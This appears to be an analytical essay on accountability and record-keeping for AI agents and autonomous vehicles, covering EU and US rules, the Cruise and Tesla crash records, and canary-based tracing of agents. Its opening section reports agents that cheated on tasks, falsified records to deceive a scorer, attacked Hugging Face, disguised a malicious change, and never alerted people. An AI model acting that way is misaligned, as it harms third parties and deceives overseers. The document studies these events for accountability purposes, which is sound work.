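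Many of the agents had impossible tasks, so they looked for ways to cheat. They falsified records because they believed an automatic scorer would check their transcripts for cheating, but OpenAI had not set up such a check. An agent has a reason to falsify any record that affects its score, so it should have no means of changing that record.

### What the agents wanted

According to a July account in Fortune (2026), the agents searched Hugging Face's data for solutions that would let them pass the test, and may not have considered this cheating.

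METR concluded instead that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could deceive it. It had GPT-5.6 Sol read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model classified 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' work. When it had to choose a main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other agents' work for about 30%. The two accounts therefore differ mostly in emphasis. METR had no time to check these classifications in detail, and says the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

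The evidence that the agents knew they were breaking the rules is stronger. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task, and one justified continuing with the words "task impossible, peers doing it". These agents intended the break-in in the narrow sense used by Cano Córdoba and colleagues, because they planned towards it. They intended it as a means of passing a test, and METR reports no sign that they wanted to damage Hugging Face for its own sake.

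Recognising that the attack was wrong rarely changed what the agents did, which is discouraging for the proposal that machines should detect their own harm and stop. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried. One agent lost part of its memory when its software reset, and later read its own messages on the board without remembering that it had sent them.

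### What the investigators could not settle

The transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. Sol made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's software with a harmless description, and Sol's summary did not make the deception clear. METR noticed no deliberate lies by Sol but is not confident it would have detected them.

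The investigators could not test their explanation of the motive by running the main model again. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers had no access either. Locking away a dangerous model is reasonable, but it prevents the most informative experiment, which would be to tell new agents truthfully that nobody would check how they had reached their answers. If they then cheated directly and left other companies alone, METR's explanation would be much more convincing. According to The Decoder, METR has said that independent investigators should be able to run every model involved in an incident, and should have complete transcripts and access to training data.

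It is also unclear how much any single agent mattered. One agent handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board, and others made the discoveries that allowed the attack to grow. If another agent would soon have made the same discovery, the first agent's degree of responsibility is lower. Audita could not have settled this because its calculation would have been far too slow for 700 participants, the main model was unavailable, and some messages were missing from the record. Most messages on the board were unsigned, and agents could post under each other's names. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began to sign their messages.

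The agents' messages also could not show how much responsibility OpenAI had. On 4 July, heavy use by agents had caused a failure in the shared software system they used to communicate. OpenAI investigated, closed the weakness that had given agents administrator access, and moved to a fresh copy of the system. The move erased the agents' earlier messages. OpenAI approved restarting the experiments on 7 July, and the new board appeared the next day. CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news article on the company's findings, reports that the behaviour behind the attack had emerged more than two months earlier, and that OpenAI considers it as much a failure of alignment (the model's goals and conduct) as of security.

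METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards and the question of how the behaviour arose in training. To judge the decision of 7 July, an investigator would need information that an agent's transcript would not contain: who approved the restart, what they had been told about the earlier messages, and what other options they considered.

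## Who must keep the record and who may read it

METR could investigate the Hugging Face attack only on terms that OpenAI accepted, because OpenAI held the transcripts. The company whose conduct is in question usually has the best evidence. The law can require it to keep that evidence and show it to others, but the rules vary between kinds of machine, and companies do not always follow them.

### Why the duty stays with people

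*Accountability* is a person's or company's duty to explain what happened and answer for it, for example by paying compensation or accepting a penalty. If the clinic's agent writes "I caused this", the entry is evidence, like a witness's statement. But the agent has no money to compensate patients, and the IT company still has to explain why it let the agent delete folders without approval. If such an entry transferred the duty to the machine, a company could escape liability by programming its machines to write one.

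*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of the harm that learning machines do. People are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it well enough. The maker of an ordinary machine can do this, and so can an operator who follows the manual. But a machine that learns in use may behave in ways that neither could have predicted. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines or accept a gap in responsibility.

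Deborah Johnson (2015) replied in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* that whether a responsibility gap exists depends on how people choose to assign duties, not on how complex the technology is. People chose the tools and permissions of the agent at the clinic, even though nobody could have predicted which folder it would delete.

Johnson's reply is convincing for legal and professional duties, but Matthias's argument is stronger for moral blame, because an agent could do unforeseeable harm even after everyone had taken reasonable precautions. A company can still owe an explanation and compensation in that case. The record of permissions and approvals helps show whether anyone took those precautions.

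### European rules on logs and evidence

The EU's AI Act requires *high-risk* systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. These include systems used for hiring or credit scoring, and safety components of products such as medical devices. The developer and the operator must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws, such as those on data protection, provide otherwise. The Act states the purposes of the logs, such as identifying risks, but lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits.

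Developers must also report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health and serious damage to property. The deadline runs from when they learn of the incident, but they must report sooner if they establish that their system probably caused it. If a machine records that it caused an incident, and someone reads that record, the developer could therefore have to report sooner. Developers may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until they have informed the authorities.

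The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law, which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. An agent that maintains a clinic's server is probably not high-risk, so the clinic would need to require logging in its contract with the IT company.

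The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A person seeking compensation must first show that the claim is plausible. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court can also require the company to present that evidence in an understandable form, which would help someone faced with a record of thousands of tool calls.

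If the company does not disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

These rules would help the clinic's patients more than the clinic. The directive compensates individuals for injury and for damage to private property or data, so the clinic could not claim for its bookings. A patient whose illness got worse because of a missed appointment might have a claim against the agent's developer. But the disclosure rule applies to the company the patient sues, and the IT company might hold the log instead.

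### Incident reports

US rules on records and reports depend on the technology and sometimes on the state. The table compares three of them with the AI Act:

| Rule | What companies must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents with high-risk systems | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| US order on automated vehicles | Specified crashes | In 2023, 1 day, with an update on day 10. Since June 2025, 5 days for serious crashes |
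| California's frontier AI law | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incidents | 72 hours |

The two state laws apply to developers of the most powerful AI models. California's definition of a critical safety incident includes death or injury resulting from a loss of control over such a model. The clinic's accident would not qualify. California also exempts the reports from its public records law, so the public will see only an anonymised annual summary.

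### What Cruise told regulators

Cruise had video of one of its robotaxis dragging a pedestrian on 2 October 2023, and it had to report the crash to NHTSA. The report form asked for a written description of events before, during and after the crash, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*. In a review whose findings Cruise published, the law firm Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials on 3 October. The firm also found that Cruise intended to play a 45-second video at each meeting and let the "video speak for itself".

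What each group learned differed widely, as government documents and Koopman's timeline show:

| Audience | What Cruise showed or told them |
|---|---|
| NHTSA | A spoken summary without the dragging, and a video whose dragging section did not play. Cruise sent the full video later that day |
| California's Department of Motor Vehicles | Cruise played or tried to play the full video. The department says Cruise did not disclose the dragging. Cruise shared the full video on 13–16 October |
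| San Francisco's transport agency, police and fire department | The full video, with a discussion of the dragging |
| Journalists | A video that ended at the moment of impact |

NHTSA therefore had the full video when it received the written report, which left out the dragging. Cruise's second report, on 11 October, also left it out, and the company did not include it until 3 November. A regulator needs an accurate description as well as the video, because its staff may not have time to study every recording and a description tells them what to look for.

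According to Koopman, Quinn Emanuel attributed the omission from the first report to a paralegal who wrote and filed it with little oversight, but internal messages show that Cruise's deputy general counsel and its communications director had both approved a draft that didn't mention the dragging. Smith's *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* quotes a Cruise vice president as saying that the company had "no obligation to share anything with the press".

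Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. But in November 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Prosecutors could revive the charge if Cruise broke the terms of its agreement with them within three years (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

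Cruise's admission is stronger evidence than the conclusion of the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Cruise made the admission against its own interest, while the firm was working for Cruise and its owner and did not interview staff at the Department of Motor Vehicles. But companies sometimes accept a charge to avoid a trial, so the admission does not show what each employee intended.

Cruise paid the federal government a $500,000 criminal fine and a $1.5 million civil penalty. California's utilities regulator fined it another $112,500, according to SFist's *Feds Issue Consent Order to Cruise With $1.5 Million Penalty* (2024). The total, about $2.1 million, was small for a company of its size. Losing its permit was far more damaging. Koopman argues that Cruise had to shut down its operations mainly because it failed to disclose the dragging, not because of the crash itself.

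### The data in the Tesla case

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, Dillon Angulo and the family of Naibel Benavides Leon spent years trying to get data that Tesla had received moments after the crash that seriously injured him and killed her. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He bent to look for his phone, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV that Angulo and Benavides Leon were standing next to.

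The car automatically sent Tesla a "collision snapshot", which included what its cameras had detected. Tesla's servers confirmed receipt, and the car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally do. The later history of the data comes mainly from Thadani and Siddiqui, in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About June 2019 | A police investigator takes two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician says the data is corrupted |
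| Summer 2024 | The plaintiffs recover the computers from the police |
| October 2024 | A hacker working for the plaintiffs finds the snapshot within minutes in a copy of the Autopilot computer's storage |
| August 2025 | A jury finds Tesla 33% responsible and orders it to pay $243 million |

The technician had said he never switched on the Autopilot computer, but Tesla withdrew his testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it. Switching on the computer could have started a software update and put the snapshot at risk. The hacker therefore opposed Tesla's proposal in 2024 to switch it on, and worked from a copy instead.

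Tesla told the jury that it had not known it had the data. According to an order of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025), Tesla says its staff can find a snapshot by searching for the identity number of the car's Autopilot computer or the trip number. But a Tesla engineer testified that someone had probably deleted the copy in the central database, while the company later said that the data had been on its servers all along. These accounts are hard to reconcile. The judge found too little evidence that Tesla had withheld the data intentionally, but she ordered the company to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering it.

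Both sides then claimed that the data supported them. It showed that the car had detected a pedestrian about 116 feet away, which at 62 mph left about 1.3 seconds. The plaintiffs said the car should have warned McGee. Tesla said the video showed that he would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. In its request for a new trial, Tesla (2025) added that the detection came from a "shadow mode", which collected data for developing future features and could not brake or steer. A record that a car detected someone therefore does not prove that the car could have braked in response.

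Tesla also argued that the dispute over the data had no bearing on whether the car was defective, and that it had turned the jury against the company. The judge had barred the plaintiffs from using Tesla's handling of the data to justify punitive damages, which made up $200 million of the award, but she let them argue that it showed "consciousness of guilt". It is therefore hard to tell how much the missing data influenced the verdict.

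The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla has since asked a federal appeals court to overturn it (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has tightened its controls and that he could not extract the data if a similar accident happened today. The plaintiffs would then depend on Tesla's own search. Under the new EU directive, a court would have to decide whether data a company says it can't find still counts as evidence it holds. The directive's disclosure rule will achieve little if courts let companies avoid it by searching badly.

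### Tracing an agent to its operator

A victim who doesn't know which company ran a machine cannot ask that company for its records. The clinic knows which company ran its agent, but if a stranger's agent had broken into the server, the clinic would have seen only commands and network addresses. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) points out that the victim sees the agent's actions, while the *vendor*, the company that hosts the agent's language model, has logs of the model's inputs and knows which account paid for them.

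Their solution is to plant a recognisable signal, called a *canary*, where the agent will read it:

1. The victim reports the agent to an authority, such as the police or a website's abuse team.
2. The authority puts the canary in a web page or message and notes when the agent reads it.
3. The authority sends the canary and a narrow time window to the vendor.
4. The vendor searches its logs for the canary and finds the matching session and account.

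The simplest canary is an unusual string of characters, such as RMA-7T4Q19. If the last six characters are random letters and digits, there are about 2.2 billion possibilities, so another customer's session is very unlikely to contain the same string by chance. Chocron and colleagues report near-perfect detection with such strings when the operator isn't trying to hide.

A malicious operator could remove strange codes or rewrite the text before it reached the model. The researchers therefore also use *semantic canaries*, which are combinations of properties such as a web page's subject, layout and style. An operator who removed these properties would also remove information that the agent needs to do its task. If five properties each appeared in 1 in 20 model calls, independently of the others, all five would appear together in only 1 call in 3.2 million.

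The method works only if the agent is still active and reads the planted content. It does not cover models that operators run on their own computers, and it relies on the vendor to keep logs and search them honestly. It also identifies only an account, which a criminal may have stolen or opened under a false name.

Tracing creates a privacy risk for innocent operators too. An authority could use the same method to identify a journalist whose agent was collecting public documents. Chocron and colleagues propose that vendors accept only authenticated requests with a legitimate basis, limit how many they process and record each one for audit. How well this protects operators depends largely on who qualifies as an authority. Requiring a court order would be a stronger safeguard than accepting a request from a website's abuse team, but it would take longer, and the agent could keep doing harm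 in the meantime.

### Privacy, secrecy and the incentive to record less

Records of harmful events often contain information about people who never agreed to be recorded. A Tesla crash snapshot always includes the car's location, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Radical Scope of Tesla's Data Hoard*. A robotaxi's video shows pedestrians, and the clinic agent's log might list patients' names. These people may need the record if the machine injures them, but otherwise they are better off if the company deletes it.

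A company can reduce this conflict by deleting routine records after a short time and keeping longer only those connected to an incident. If an investigation needs two hours of a six-month log, which covers about 4,300 hours, the company can still delete more than 99.9% of it on schedule. Keeping routine records for six months would be enough in the case of the clinic's deletion, but perhaps not in the case of the bank chatbot's unsuitable mortgage.

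Trade secrets are a weaker reason for withholding records from investigators, because a court or regulator can examine the records in confidence. Companies also tend to define secrets broadly. Smith notes that the public version of the technical report on the Cruise crash conceals even the number of external camera views the vehicle could capture. Releasing that number would probably do Cruise little damage, though competitors might want it.

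A more serious problem is that companies may record less if their records help people sue them. Suppose a company facing a €1 million claim would lose 50% of the time with a detailed log but only 20% of the time without one. The log then costs it an average of €300,000 per claim. A duty to disclose existing evidence makes this worse, because a company can avoid disclosure by keeping no records.

The EU directive partly corrects this incentive. Courts must presume a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement that protects against the harm in question. Under the directive's preamble, this covers products that lack a legally required means of logging. If that presumption raised the company's chance of losing without a log to 70%, keeping the log would save it €200,000 per claim. But the incentive changes only where another law requires a log, and probably none does for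 the clinic's agent.

Good records can also protect a company. Cruise's data showed that a human driver hit the pedestrian first, and Tesla called the recovered snapshot "amazingly helpful". A company can't know before an accident whether the record will help or hurt it, so it has less reason to avoid recording. The rules on preserving records matter most after the accident, when the company does know.

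### Who should hold the record

No single custodian is satisfactory in every respect:

| Custodian | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Already has the data and can use it to prevent a repeat | May lose or withhold evidence against itself |
| Developer | Can compare incidents across its customers | May be at fault, and receives its customers' private data |
| Regulator | Can demand reports and compare companies | Must protect a large store of private data that its staff may rarely examine |
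| Independent body | Has no stake in the outcome | Needs money, expertise and legal powers |

A combination would probably work best. The operator would keep the routine log, but after an incident it would have to lock the relevant part and send a copy to an independent body within a day or so. That body could then give the regulator, the courts and the injured person access to what each needs. At the clinic, the IT company would send the morning's entries, keep the rest of the log and delete it on schedule. The operator would still decide at first what counted as an incident, so the clinic should also be able to trigger the lock.

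The Tesla case shows why the copy should leave the company early. The computers survived for five years only because the police had kept them. If an independent body had held a copy of the snapshot from April 2019, it could have given it to both sides, and their dispute would have been almost entirely about the crash itself.

Such a body could work the way air accident investigators do. Under international rules, the only purpose of an air accident investigation is to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame or liability. In the US, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates. By law, no one may use its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, and the board may not release cockpit voice recordings to the public, though it can publish transcripts of relevant parts. Pilots and engineers have less reason to hide mistakes from investigators who are not trying to punish them.

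This separation might have helped with Cruise, whose leaders had what Quinn Emanuel called an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. But they were also trying to protect the company's public image, and a safety body could not have removed that motive. An independent body could investigate only a small share of accidents involving agents, because agents have so many operators and their accidents are much less visible than plane crashes. It might choose those that caused serious injury or affected many people.

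Victims can still have evidence when safety investigations are kept separate from lawsuits. In the US, lawyers can use the factual material from an air accident investigation, but not the board's conclusions. The same division would suit autonomous machines. If the IT company's technician told a safety investigator that he had never checked for a backup, his statement could be kept out of a patient's lawsuit, but the patient could still use the record of the deletion command.
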